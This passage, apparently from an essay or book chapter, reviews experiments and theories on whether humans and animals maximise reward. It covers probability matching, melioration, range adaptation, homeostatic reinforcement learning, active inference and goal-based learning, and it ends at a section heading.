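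Most people have heard that heroin feels extraordinarily good but have never tried to get any. This is weaker evidence against the aim claim than it seems, because heroin is illegal and dangerous, so a careful hedonist would also avoid it. The same applies to electrodes, which require brain surgery costing tens of thousands of dollars. Offering people a safe, cheap and legal device would be a fairer test, but no such device exists.

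The regrets of people who do pursue the reward signal are stronger evidence that humans want more than reward. Smokers pay for courses to help them quit, and Portenoy's patient asked others to take her stimulator away. If these people wanted only reward, they could regret only choosing an inefficient way to get it. Some do say that the drug stopped being fun, but others say that they neglected their children, and they seem to mean that this was bad for the children.

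## Laboratory tasks with a known best choice

Experimenters can test the performance claim in a laboratory task because they set the payoffs and can calculate the best strategy. They can't do the same for Portenoy's patient, because nobody can work out how much reward she would have had if she had never owned a stimulator. The laboratory test assumes that the volunteers want the money or points on offer.

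### Guessing the next light

In one classic game, either a green or a red light comes on in each round, and a volunteer earns a small payment for every correct guess. Suppose that green comes on 70 per cent of the time, at random. Someone who always guesses green is right in 70 per cent of rounds. Many people instead guess green about 70 per cent of the time and red about 30 per cent, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The proportion of rounds they get right is only

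$$(0.7 \times 0.7) + (0.3 \times 0.3) = 0.58$$

Predicting the lights by coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time. Always predicting the more common light would raise this by 20 percentage points, while matching, which means predicting each light as often as it comes on, would raise it by 8.

Most of the more than 1,500 students tested in *Is probability matching smart?* (2003) did not choose the best strategy. Rubinstein (2002) asked two classes to guess the colours of five hidden cards. Green was the most likely colour for every card, but only 42 per cent of one class and 38 per cent of the other guessed green all five times. About 30 per cent spread their guesses roughly in proportion to the colours' probabilities.

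Those students made only a few guesses. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) had 39 people choose between two shapes 480 times for money. One shape won 70 per cent of the time. In the last 60 rounds, 13 people chose the better shape every time or almost every time, and 8 fell between matching and the best strategy. The other 18 matched or chose more or less at random.

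In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) found that large proportions of people adopted the best strategy when given large payments, regular feedback and a great deal of practice, and that all three contributed. Shanks and his colleagues took this as support for rational choice theory. The result shows that many people can find the best strategy in a simple game, but few decisions outside the laboratory come with hundreds of identical attempts and feedback on each. Practice alone may not be enough, since Saldana and colleagues found much the same mixture of strategies after 480 rounds as after 240.

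One explanation for matching is that people don't believe the sequence is random. Finding a pattern in the lights would let them be right every time, so they keep testing patterns, and their guesses end up roughly as varied as the lights. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, describe earlier experiments in which people chose better when a second task occupied their working memory, presumably because they could no longer look for patterns. More options also make patterns harder to find. When Saldana and colleagues added a third shape, 26 of 39 people ended up choosing the best one almost every time.

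Baboons played a similar game for pellets of wheat. After 2,400 rounds, every baboon was choosing the better shape almost all the time. In another version, a baboon that chose wrongly could correct its mistake and still get the pellet. Most of the baboons then stopped favouring the better shape and touched the same place on the screen each time. People who could correct their mistakes without losing money kept choosing much as before. They may have wanted to avoid the extra click, or cared about being right as well as being paid.

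The search for patterns can't explain all matching. *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* (Koehler and James, 2014) describes an experiment in which people saw ten pairs of cups, each with one green and one red cup. A die with seven green faces and three red ones had determined which cup in each pair hid a coin. People made all ten guesses before anyone lifted a cup, so they had no sequence of results to study. Matching was still one of the two most common strategies.

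Koehler and James think that people automatically expect seven greens and three reds, and then guess accordingly. After the volunteers had finished guessing, the researchers described matching and always guessing green, and asked which would earn more. Over 40 per cent of those who had matched chose always guessing green. In a second experiment, people who compared the strategies before they played were more likely to guess green every time. At least some matchers therefore wanted the coins but hadn't thought of the best way to get them. Their choices are evidence against the performance claim, but not against the idea that they were trying to get the experimenter's reward.

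### When the better option makes things worse

Probability matching is easy to confuse with the *matching law*, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961 after experiments with pigeons. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the numbers of pecks at two keys, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the numbers of rewards the pigeon gets from them, the law says that

$$\frac{B_1}{B_1 + B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

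A pigeon that gets 20 of its 30 grains from the left key should make two thirds of its pecks there. Pecks on either key then bring the same average reward.

Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found strong evidence of probability matching in a game with real money. They use "the matching law" as another name for this behaviour, but someone who matches probabilities in the light game breaks Herrnstein's matching law. In 100 rounds she guesses green 70 times and wins 49, and guesses red 30 times and wins 9. Green makes up 70 per cent of her guesses but 84 per cent of her wins, and the law requires those shares to be equal. To satisfy it, she would have to guess the same colour every time.

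Herrnstein and William Vaughan explained the law by *melioration*, the tendency to shift towards whichever option currently gives more reward. In the light game this leads to the best strategy. It can lead to poor choices when taking the better option now reduces the reward from every option later. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a workaholic whose long hours damage his family life. As evenings at home become less pleasant, work looks better by comparison, which gives him a reason to work even more.

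They also describe a 1986 experiment that put 17 people in a similar position. The volunteers had ten minutes to press either of two keys, and every press earned two cents. After each press they had to wait before pressing again. The wait was always two seconds shorter after the first key, but both waits grew longer the more of the last ten presses had been on the first key.

Suppose someone who has recently pressed only the second key faces a wait of 4 seconds if she presses it again and 2 seconds if she presses the first. Pressing the first key saves her 2 seconds now but adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten waits, a total of 4 seconds. If she always presses the second key, she waits 4 seconds each time, makes 150 presses and earns $3, whereas always pressing the first means 6-second waits, 100 presses and $2. In the real experiment, too, always pressing the first key earned 67 per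 cent of the maximum.

None of the 17 participants found the best strategy. All but one pressed the first key more often than the second, and more than 40 per cent pressed it at least nine times out of ten. In six further experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues found that people did worse when the effects of a choice were spread over a longer sequence, and when the keys affected the speed of payments rather than their size. Telling people how to earn the most only partly solved the problem.

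Herrnstein and colleagues considered two reasons why people might meliorate. They may not understand how their choices affect later payoffs, or they may understand but find the immediate payoff too tempting. Later experiments mostly support the first reason. According to *A Re-Examination of Melioration and Rational Choice* (2002), people chose well when the options differed in payoff size, which is easy to see. When the options differed in the probability of a payoff, people chose the one that was better in the short term, but practice without rewards could overcome this.

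Stillwell and Tunney (2012), in *Individuals' insight into intrapersonal externalities*, made the delayed cost visible. Their 49 volunteers began each session with 150 units to spend. One button always gave 10 points and the other always gave 5. The number of units that a press used up was

$$1 + 2p$$

where $p$ is the share of the last ten presses that had gone to the 10-point button. A person who always took 5 points spent one unit each time and finished with 750 points. A person who always took 10 soon found herself spending three units a time, ran out after 53 presses and finished with 530. The best plan was to take 5 points until the units were nearly gone and then switch, for a total of 765.

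Over eight sessions people increasingly did this, including the switch at the end. They averaged about 5,020 points out of a possible 6,120. Paying them by the point made no difference to their choices, so their early mistakes probably weren't due to a lack of motivation. People on a fixed payment learned more about how the game worked, perhaps because exploring didn't reduce their pay.

The successful players chose well without working out the whole rule. Many of them believed that pressing the 10-point button always increased the number of units the next press would use, when in fact that number couldn't rise above three. Outside the laboratory, though, an overworked man has no counter showing how much each late evening reduces his family's goodwill.

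### Values learned in pairs

People can also learn which option is better in each of several choices and then choose a worse option when the options appear in new combinations. In a 2018 study by Sophie Bavard, Stefano Palminteri and their colleagues, 60 people learned about pairs of symbols by trial and error. A win was worth 1.00 in one pair and 0.10 in another. The better symbol in each pair won 75 per cent of the time and the worse one 25 per cent.

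The experimenters then paired the symbols differently. The better symbol from the low-paying pair was worth 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.075 on average, and the worse symbol from the high-paying pair was worth 0.25 × 1.00 = 0.25, so people should have favoured the second. But across all the new pairs, they chose the first 71 per cent of the times it appeared and the second only 41 per cent, according to a reanalysis of the data in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023).

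In a later experiment by Bavard's group, 800 people chose between two such symbols. One had a 25 per cent chance of 10 points and the other a 75 per cent chance of 1 point. The first was worth over three times as much on average, but people chose it only 42 per cent of the time, less often than if they had chosen at random.

Bavard and Palminteri explain this by *range adaptation*. On this account, people judge each outcome against the best and worst outcomes available in the same context:

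$$\text{adapted reward} = \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

A win of 0.10 in the low-paying pair becomes (0.10 − 0)/(0.10 − 0) = 1, and a win of 1.00 in the high-paying pair also becomes 1. The two symbols then have learned values of 0.75 and 0.25, so the symbol that is worth less has the higher learned value.

Molinaro and Collins propose that people also reward themselves for reaching a goal, in this case picking the best option available. The reward they learn from is a mixture:

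$$\omega \times \text{goal reached} + (1 - \omega) \times r$$

Reaching the goal counts as 1 and missing it as 0, and $\omega$ (omega) is the weight given to the goal. In the 2018 data $\omega$ averaged 0.55, which leaves a weight of 0.45 for the amount won. We assume for simplicity that people feel they have reached the goal whenever they get the best outcome in the pair. A win of 0.10 is then worth 0.55 + (0.45 × 0.10) = 0.595, and the symbol that gives it 75 per cent of the time is worth about 0.45. A win of 1.00 is worth 1, and the symbol that gives it 25 per cent of the time is worth only 0.25, so this account predicts the same mistake.

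To separate the two explanations, Molinaro and Collins gave 50 people two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low symbol worth about 14 points, a middle one worth about 50 and a high one worth about 86. People sometimes chose from all three symbols in a set and sometimes from only two. In the first set, the middle symbol often appeared with just the low one, so choosing it often met the goal, but in the second set it often appeared with just the high one, so it was usually the wrong choice.

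Range adaptation gives both middle symbols the same value, (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. But when the two appeared together, people chose the one from the first set 76 per cent of the time. Although they had seen the points for every symbol, they also rated that one higher, at 56 out of 100 on average compared with 39 for the other.

Range adaptation could also explain this result if people treated each pair as a separate context. The first middle symbol would then have been the best of its pair, with an adapted reward of 1, and the second would have been the worst of its pair, with an adapted reward of 0. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran a version in which the third symbol and its points stayed on the screen even when people couldn't choose it, and they got the same result. This makes the explanation less plausible, though people may still have ignored a symbol they couldn't choose. In the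 2018 data, range adaptation described slightly more people than the goal model did, so both processes may be involved.

If reaching a goal is rewarding in itself, these people's reward function included more than points. But that doesn't excuse their mistakes or rescue the performance claim. A person who picks the 1-point symbol over the 10-point one in the final test gets fewer points and also fails to pick the best option available. She is relying on satisfactions from earlier choices that no longer apply.

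### Planning, memory and habit

A person might reach any of these choices by planning, by following stored values or in some other way. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed the *two-step task* to distinguish planning from following stored values. Suppose a volunteer first chooses between two symbols. The left symbol takes her to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and the right symbol reverses these odds. On each screen she makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so she has to keep learning.

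Unusual rounds help show how a person is learning. Suppose she chooses left, lands on the blue screen, which is unlikely after choosing left, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose left again because left led to a win, whereas a planner becomes more likely to choose *right* because it usually leads to blue, which now looks promising. Daw's 17 volunteers seemed to combine both kinds of learning. Prediction errors in their ventral striatum also reflected both, although the standard theory predicted only the model-free kind there.

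Hundreds of later experiments used the task to measure how much people rely on habit and planning. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) questioned this use of it in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. They explained the task more fully to volunteers through a story in which magic carpets usually flew to one mountain, but the wind sometimes blew them to another. These volunteers behaved almost entirely like planners.

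Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated planners with a mistaken model of the task. One treated a particular symbol on the first screen as unlucky. It planned sensibly on that assumption, but the usual analysis classified it as partly model-free. Feher da Silva and Hare found signs that many real volunteers had misunderstood the task too, so some of the "habit" that earlier researchers measured may have been planning with a mistaken model.

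The original two-step task provides little evidence about the performance claim, because Wouter Kool and colleagues showed in 2016 that planning in it earns hardly any more money than model-free learning. It provides more evidence about people's aims, since the volunteers evidently planned in order to get money. But as in the drug experiments, they never had to choose between the money and the brain signal that came with it.

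Anne Collins (2025) raises a different doubt in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*. She reanalysed seven data sets from 594 people who had learned which of three keys went with each of several pictures. They received accurate feedback after each press. People could remember the answers when there were only two or three pictures, but they learned slowly when there were six. Researchers had usually explained this slow learning by model-free values that rose with each reward.

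Collins found that two other processes explained the data better. The first is working memory, which quickly stores what has just worked but holds little and loses it soon. The second is a habit-like process that strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed, whether or not it was correct.

The habit process can help people choose correctly even though it does not track reward. Suppose that someone sees a picture ten times, and her memory leads her to the right key on seven of them. The habit process has then strengthened the right key seven times and the wrong ones only three times in total, so it comes to favour the right key. To a researcher who assumes that people store values, this looks like a value slowly rising. One difference is that a value learner should avoid keys that have already proved wrong, whereas people with many pictures to learn tended to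 repeat their mistakes.

The habit process resembles the action prediction errors that researchers found in the tail of the mouse striatum, which also strengthen an action just because the animal has performed it. If Collins is right, outcomes in this task shape behaviour mainly through what people remember. Her conclusion may not extend to games such as Bavard's, where the same choice sometimes wins and sometimes loses, so remembering the last result is less useful.

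Researchers who fit models to choices can only compare models that somebody has thought of. To look for strategies without specifying them in advance, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained very small artificial neural networks to predict the next choice of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. Networks with one to four units often predicted choices better than the standard models did.

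The networks are so small that the researchers could plot how each choice and outcome changed a network's internal state. The plots revealed patterns that the standard models leave out. For example, how much a subject learned from an outcome could depend on how strongly it already preferred one option. A network with a single unit has to summarise the whole past in one number, such as how strongly the subject prefers the left option. If such a network predicts choices well, the subject need not have stored a separate value for each option. However, a network can predict someone's choices without working the way their brain does.

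### Whether the brain computes value

The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that brains usually compute economic value, meaning a number that gives the worth of any item on a common scale, so that one could compare an orange with an hour of free time. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021), they accept that people can work out such values when they need to, but they think people mostly choose in other ways.

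A person looking for a flat could give each one a total score for price, size and neighbourhood, and take the highest scorer. Or she could compare the flats on price alone, and look at size only if the prices are close. Experiments in which people uncover information piece by piece suggest that they tend to compare options one feature at a time. People can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which they couldn't do if they always ranked options on a single stable scale.

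Many researchers have nevertheless found neurons whose firing rises with the value of an option, particularly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes. Hayden and Niv reply that many other things also rise with value, including attention and the vigour of the animal's movements. In one early experiment, neurons fired weakly for an option when it was paired with a better one and strongly when it was paired with a worse one. Their firing looks more like a record of which option the animal prefers than a measure of what each is worth.

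Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If a monkey's neurons represent value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice together should produce about the same activity as one offer of 0.10 ml, even if the monkey has never seen that combination before. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test.

They also describe how an animal could learn to choose well without storing the value of any option. In an *actor–critic* model, the critic learns how much reward to expect in a situation. The actor strengthens an action when the result beats that expectation and weakens it when the result falls short. Suppose four actions give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It has learned one of the best actions, but its strengths don't show that the fourth action is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

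This can explain a result from Palminteri and colleagues. People preferred the better symbol from a pair that lost money to the worse symbol from a pair that won money. They had learned to choose the first and avoid the second, and they kept doing so when the two appeared together. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that range adaptation can also explain such context effects.

Recordings from neurons also provide evidence that the brain represents value. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) let monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices, and used the choices to work out how much of one juice was worth a drop of the other. The activity of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was, so these neurons were not merely identifying the juice. In later work, the same researchers found that many neurons responded to a juice in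 much the same way whatever the alternative was.

Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues (2020) passed weak electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex while monkeys considered two juices. The monkeys' choices shifted as they would if the current had raised the juices' values, and stronger currents disrupted the choices. So neurons in this region affect what monkeys choose and don't just reflect a decision made elsewhere. Hayden and Niv could still say that the current changed a preference directly, without changing a value.

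They think this last dispute may be impossible to settle, because scientists have no measure of value independent of preference. But the additivity test would at least be informative. The monkeys in these experiments also made trade-offs between juices many hundreds of times, and computing values might be worthwhile in just that situation. Brains can probably represent value, but it is unclear how often they do. If they seldom do, people may still learn from reward, as the actor does, but they would maximise value at most in the economist's "as if" sense.

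### Errors that might be optimal

Defenders of the performance claim can reply that the experimenter's best choice assumes unlimited memory, attention and precision, which nobody has. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call people *resource-rational* if they make the best use of their limited mental resources.

Range adaptation may help people learn when their neurons can signal only a limited number of reward levels. Suppose that a group of neurons can signal eleven levels, from 0 to 10. If each level stands for one point, the neurons can't distinguish a win of 0.10 points from no win, and the person can never learn which symbol in the low-reward pair is better. If the neurons rescale so that the top level stands for 0.10 points, she can learn it easily. The rescaling can lead her to choose the worse symbol later if someone mixes the pairs, but in most of life that may seldom happen.

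If rescaling helps only when contexts stay separate, as this version of the defence holds, people should rescale less when they expect to compare options across contexts. Molinaro and Collins report that Keno Juechems and colleagues found roughly this. After people had faced choices that mixed contexts, their later choices depended less on context. In another experiment, people who had to estimate the amounts the options paid showed weaker context effects than people who had to say how they felt about the options. The second result suggests that the limit isn't a fixed property of neurons, since the effects varied with the question people were asked. A defender can say that remembering exact amounts takes effort, which people make only when they have a reason to.

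Probability matching may be a by-product of searching for patterns, a strategy that usually works. As this explanation predicts, Saldana and colleagues report that people who match in a random sequence do better than others when the sequence has a pattern. Limited memory is a poor explanation, because people match *less* when a second task takes up their memory.

They also describe an evolutionary defence of matching by Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo. Suppose that animals can nest in a valley, which is safe in 70 per cent of years, or on a hill, which is safe only in the other years. If they all choose the valley, the first bad year wipes them out, so a lineage whose members vary their choices will last longer. Matching would then help the lineage while harming many of its members. This might explain where the tendency came from, but a student who guesses red for three of her ten cups still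 gives up coins without any benefit in return.

In the cups game, people who matched could expect to win 5.8 of the ten one-dollar coins instead of 7, so matching cost them $1.20 on average. They had no pattern to look for and little to remember. A defender of reward optimisation could say, perhaps rightly, that $1.20 wasn't worth thinking harder for. An experimenter could check by raising the stakes, but if people still matched for $120, the defender could decide that thinking is more of a burden than he had supposed.

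The defence is testable when researchers measure the limit separately from the mistakes. For example, they could test people's memory first, then predict who will make which mistakes and how those mistakes will change when the task gets easier. If they instead infer the limit from the mistakes, every choice is optimal for someone with suitable limits, just as every choice maximises some reward function.

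## Experiments on bodily needs and self-chosen goals

In the laboratory games, the experimenter chose points or money as the reward, but nobody makes that choice for a person in ordinary life. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield (2019) call this the "reward paradox". A program that plays a video game receives its score through a dedicated channel, whereas a person's brain has to turn sensations into rewards itself.

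The value of an outcome also depends on the person's state. A hamburger is worth a lot to a hungry man, less if he is nervous about an exam, and perhaps nothing if he is a vegetarian. A modeller can treat hunger as part of the man's environment, but Juechems and Summerfield find this less convincing for moods and moral convictions. They add that the points a program earns in a video game are gone once it has learned from them, but a meal stays in the body and wages stay in the bank, and both affect what the person needs next. Experimenters usually avoid this complication by ending the session when a monkey is no longer thirsty.

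### Rewards as substitutes for fitness

Evolution may have supplied the reward function, but an animal deciding which berries to eat needs rewards that arrive sooner than reproductive success does.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) defines the best reward function for a learner as the one that produces the highest average fitness across the environments the learner might be born into. The researchers looked for it in a simulation where an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. These locations varied from one lifetime to the next. Eating ended the agent's hunger for a single step, and every step without hunger added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty.

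Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the agent was hungry nearly all the time. It gives thirst a small penalty of 0.04. Many reward functions did better than the best one based on fitness alone, and all of them penalised thirst. An agent rewarded only for fitness presumably took longer to learn that drinking now lets it eat later. But when the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agent was very good at avoiding thirst and had low fitness.

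Evolution may reward a learner for a proxy, something that has no fitness value in itself, and an animal can pursue the proxy without improving its fitness. For example, hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no nourishment, because sweetness was a good guide to energy before chemists invented artificial sweeteners. An animal that drinks saccharin all day may maximise its reward and still starve.

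In Singh's simulation, a program compared the reward functions and selected the best one. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit slightly altered reward functions from their parents and die of hunger or old age, which is closer to natural selection. Simulations like these show that selection can produce rewards that differ from fitness, but they can't establish which rewards people have.

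*On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) cites behavioural evidence that some rewards are innate. Food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain matter to virtually everyone. In every culture researchers have examined, very young children also try to bond and cooperate with adults, which suggests that some social rewards are innate too. Evolution is much less likely to have supplied a reward for becoming a lawyer.

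### Reward as the relief of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a more exact account of bodily rewards. The body keeps quantities such as temperature and blood sugar close to certain *set points*. Keramati and Gutkin call the distance from the set point *drive*, and define reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces it. In the simplest case, with one quantity $h$ and a set point of 100,

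$$r = |100 - h_{\text{before}}| - |100 - h_{\text{after}}|$$

Let $h$ be the amount of water in an animal's body, with a setpoint of 100, and suppose a drink adds 20. If $h$ is 60, the drink reduces the distance to the setpoint from 40 to 20, so the reward is 20. If $h$ is 95, the same drink raises it to 115, which increases the distance from 5 to 15, so the reward is −10.

This simple version implies that a drink at 60 is no more rewarding than a drink at 80, although the animal is much thirstier at 60. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let drive grow faster than distance. If drive is the square of the distance, the drink at 60 gives a reward of 40² − 20² = 1,200, three times the reward of the drink at 80, which is 20² − 0² = 400. The full theory adds up the distances for many needs, so it also predicts whether food or water would help the animal more.

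Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal with these rewards does best by keeping its body stable, provided that it discounts the future. Consider an animal at 60 that can drink until it reaches 100 and then stay there. Alternatively, it can run about until it falls to 20 and then drink until it reaches 100. In the simple version, its rewards are 40 and 0 on the first plan, and −40 and 80 on the second. Both plans add up to 40, so an animal that didn't discount would be indifferent between them, even if falling to 20 might kill it. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the first plan is still worth 40 but the second is worth only

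$$-40 + (0.9 \times 80) = 32$$

Impatience therefore has a use, because it makes the animal return to the set point promptly.

The proof also means that we can't tell from an animal's drinking whether it wants the reward or a stable body, since both aims lead to the same behaviour. But it predicts that people won't make themselves thirsty to enjoy a drink, because falling from 100 to 60 loses 40 units of reward and climbing back later regains only 36 after discounting. That prediction looks doubtful, since people skip lunch before a feast and go for long walks to work up an appetite. They may be after the pleasure of eating, which needn't match the size of the need that eating relieves.

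An animal may also have to learn what an outcome is worth in a new bodily state. Rigoli describes a 1992 experiment by Bernard Balleine, who trained hungry rats to press a lever for food and then let some of them eat their fill. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones when the lever no longer delivered anything, but gave up after a few trials when it did deliver food. They had eaten this food only when hungry, so they had to learn that it was worth less to them when they were full. By contrast, Robinson and Berridge's salt-deprived rats approached the salt lever before they had tasted salt in their new state. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies Keramati and Gutkin's theory to dopamine in salt-deprived animals. Some needs seem to immediately change what an animal wants, while others do so only after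 experience.

The theory accounts well for behaviour that prevents a need from arising. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, always after the same cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same, because warming up before the alcohol kept them closer to the set point overall.

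Psychologists had already lost faith in an older theory of this type, partly because of the saccharin result. Saccharin doesn't reduce the need for food, and animals also keep eating after experimenters have put food directly into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain has to estimate from taste how much an outcome will reduce a need, and that the estimate can be wrong. This is plausible and may help explain why people overeat very tasty food, but it means that the animal learns from *estimated* relief, which is again a proxy. Juechems and Summerfield, who favour the theory, accept that people do some things just because they like them, such as eating more dessert when already full.

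### Preferred states in place of reward

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that the brain needs no separate notion of reward. According to his *free energy principle*, organisms try to reduce the error and uncertainty in their predictions. They can do this by changing their predictions or by acting to make them come true, which he calls *active inference*. On this account, a thirsty woman drinks because she expects, in the theory's special sense of the word, to be hydrated. The states she expects to occupy are what other theorists call rewards.

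Keramati and Gutkin point out that their drive can be written as *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the organism in a given state. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* makes a similar connection. Suppose the woman expects to be well watered with probability 0.88 and thirsty with probability 0.12. Being well watered then has a surprise of −ln 0.88 = 0.13, and being thirsty has a surprise of −ln 0.12 = 2.12, so a drink that ends her thirst reduces surprise by about 2. A reinforcement learner that receives a reward of 2 for being well watered and 0 for being thirsty would also drink.

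The translation works for any list of rewards. If each state $s$ has a reward $r(s)$, a modeller can set

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{r(s')}}$$

The surprise of a state is then a constant minus its reward, so the least surprising state is always the most rewarding one. This is why critics say that active inference merely renames reward. If they are right, Friston's claim that natural selection gave organisms their expectations amounts to Singh and colleagues' claim that it gave them their rewards.

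If "expectation" keeps its ordinary meaning, the theory adds something new but seems to be false. *The utilitarian brain* (Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who thinks she will probably fail an exam and studies anyway, in case she passes. People have also died for political causes they knew were hopeless. A defender of the theory could say that at some deeper level the student "expects" good grades. Hemmatian and colleagues object that this makes the word so vague that nobody could test the theory.

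They do not object to versions that include a person's preferences as a separate component. Such versions may describe well how people weigh getting what they want against finding things out. But the preferences serve as a reward function, and we still need to know where they come from.

### Goals as set points

Juechems and Summerfield think that people also acquire set points for things like wealth, professional status and moral worth. In their example, a schoolgirl decides to become a lawyer without comparing the total reward of every possible career, which would take impossibly long. She then does whatever brings her closer to that goal, such as studying for her exams instead of seeing her friends. Each step towards the goal is rewarding, as each drink is to a thirsty animal.

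In one cited study, taxi drivers tended to stop work once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could have earned much more. A driver who wanted the most money for his hours would work longer on busy days and go home early on quiet ones. These drivers seem to have treated earnings somewhat as a thirsty animal treats water, stopping once they had enough.

Juechems and colleagues also gave people a virtual zoo to fill with lions and elephants. On each turn, volunteers chose between offers containing different numbers of each animal. Their pay depended on whichever animal the zoo had fewer of, so a zoo with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units. Volunteers gave about equal weight to the size of the offers and to which animal they were short of. Activity in a region at the front of the brain tracked how much a choice restored the balance, regardless of the total number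 of animals. However, someone who cared only about money would also have aimed for balance, because it increased their pay. The experiment shows that brains can keep track of distance from a goal, but not that people want balance for its own sake.

Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the goal from the reward more cleanly. In most choice experiments, people have to pick the option they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits the instruction. Frömer and colleagues sometimes asked people to pick the *worst* option instead. Both choices and brain activity depended more on how well an option fitted the instruction than on how rewarding it was. They did find separate signals of expected reward, but some of the activity that earlier researchers took for an option's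 value may have reflected how well it suited the task.

### Learning from an image called "goal"

If goals can define reward, people should be able to learn from an outcome that matters only because someone told them to aim for it. In 2022, Samuel McDougle and colleagues found that volunteers could learn from unfamiliar abstract images that the experimenters had labelled as goals, and that these images engaged some of the brain's reward circuits. But the volunteers learned less well from the images than from points.

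In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2025) tried to find out why, using six experiments, two of which they had reported before. In each block of trials, a volunteer saw six pictures 12 times each and had to learn which of three keys went with each picture. In some blocks, a correct press brought up "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In the others, each trial began with two fractal patterns, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal", and a correct press brought up the goal pattern. Volunteers pressed another key to "collect" a success, to show that they had recognised it.

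In one experiment, both patterns changed on every trial. The 90 volunteers pressed the correct key 80 per cent of the time when they learned from points and 67 per cent when they learned from goals, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Failure to recognise the goals can't easily explain the gap, because 95 per cent of their responses at the collecting stage were correct. When another 93 people had the same goal pattern throughout, they scored 80 per cent with points and 77 per cent with goals, and the gap had almost vanished by the end of a block. These people liked the two patterns about equally at the start, but by the end they rated the goal pattern 0.65 higher on a five-point scale.

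Molinaro and Collins then varied the number of goals, giving 54 volunteers blocks with one to four pairs of patterns. Accuracy fell as the number of pairs rose. This is surprising because only one pair mattered on any trial, and the screen had just shown which pattern was the goal, so volunteers didn't need to remember the others. Molinaro and Collins think that people try to find one rule that covers all the goals, and that this takes up working memory they need for learning the keys.

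If so, people should learn better when a simple rule separates goals from nongoals. In the next experiment, 51 people had four goal images and four nongoal images, which differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks one feature was enough to tell goals from nongoals. For example, every goal might be a filled shape. In other blocks people had to consider all three features. They learned better with the simple rule. By the second block of each kind, they were right 71 per cent of the time with it and 61 per cent without it, although they had seen the goals equally often.

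Two further experiments, each with 51 people, tested simpler explanations. One tested whether familiarity was enough, in which case people should learn better from goals that come back more often. Accuracy showed no clear trend: it was 66, 61 and 64 per cent when the same goal returned on 75, 50 and 25 per cent of a picture's trials. The other tested whether the latest instruction was enough, in which case an image's earlier meaning shouldn't matter. Accuracy was 55 per cent when two patterns kept exchanging the labels "Goal" and "Nongoal", and 62 per cent when the labels stayed the same.

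People who collected goals more quickly also learned more from them, which fits the idea that a simple rule frees up memory. Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that good learners may collect quickly because they already expect to be right.

These experiments show that an instruction can, with some effort from the volunteer, turn almost anything into useful feedback, but they don't quite show that the feedback becomes a *reward*. A volunteer who sees a fractal labelled "Goal" learns that she pressed the right key, and she could simply remember this, as Collins's own account of working memory and habit suggests. The activity in reward circuits and the growing fondness for the pattern suggest that it does become a reward. But the striatum also responds to surprises unrelated to reward, and the 0.65-point difference in fondness is modest.

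Rigoli also argues that a volunteer who follows an instruction may not value success in the task at all. She may want to feel capable, avoid boredom or please the experimenter, and the fractal would then be only a means to that end. The volunteers were also students following someone else's instructions, and Molinaro and Collins say researchers still need to test goals that people set for themselves.

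### Goals that people choose

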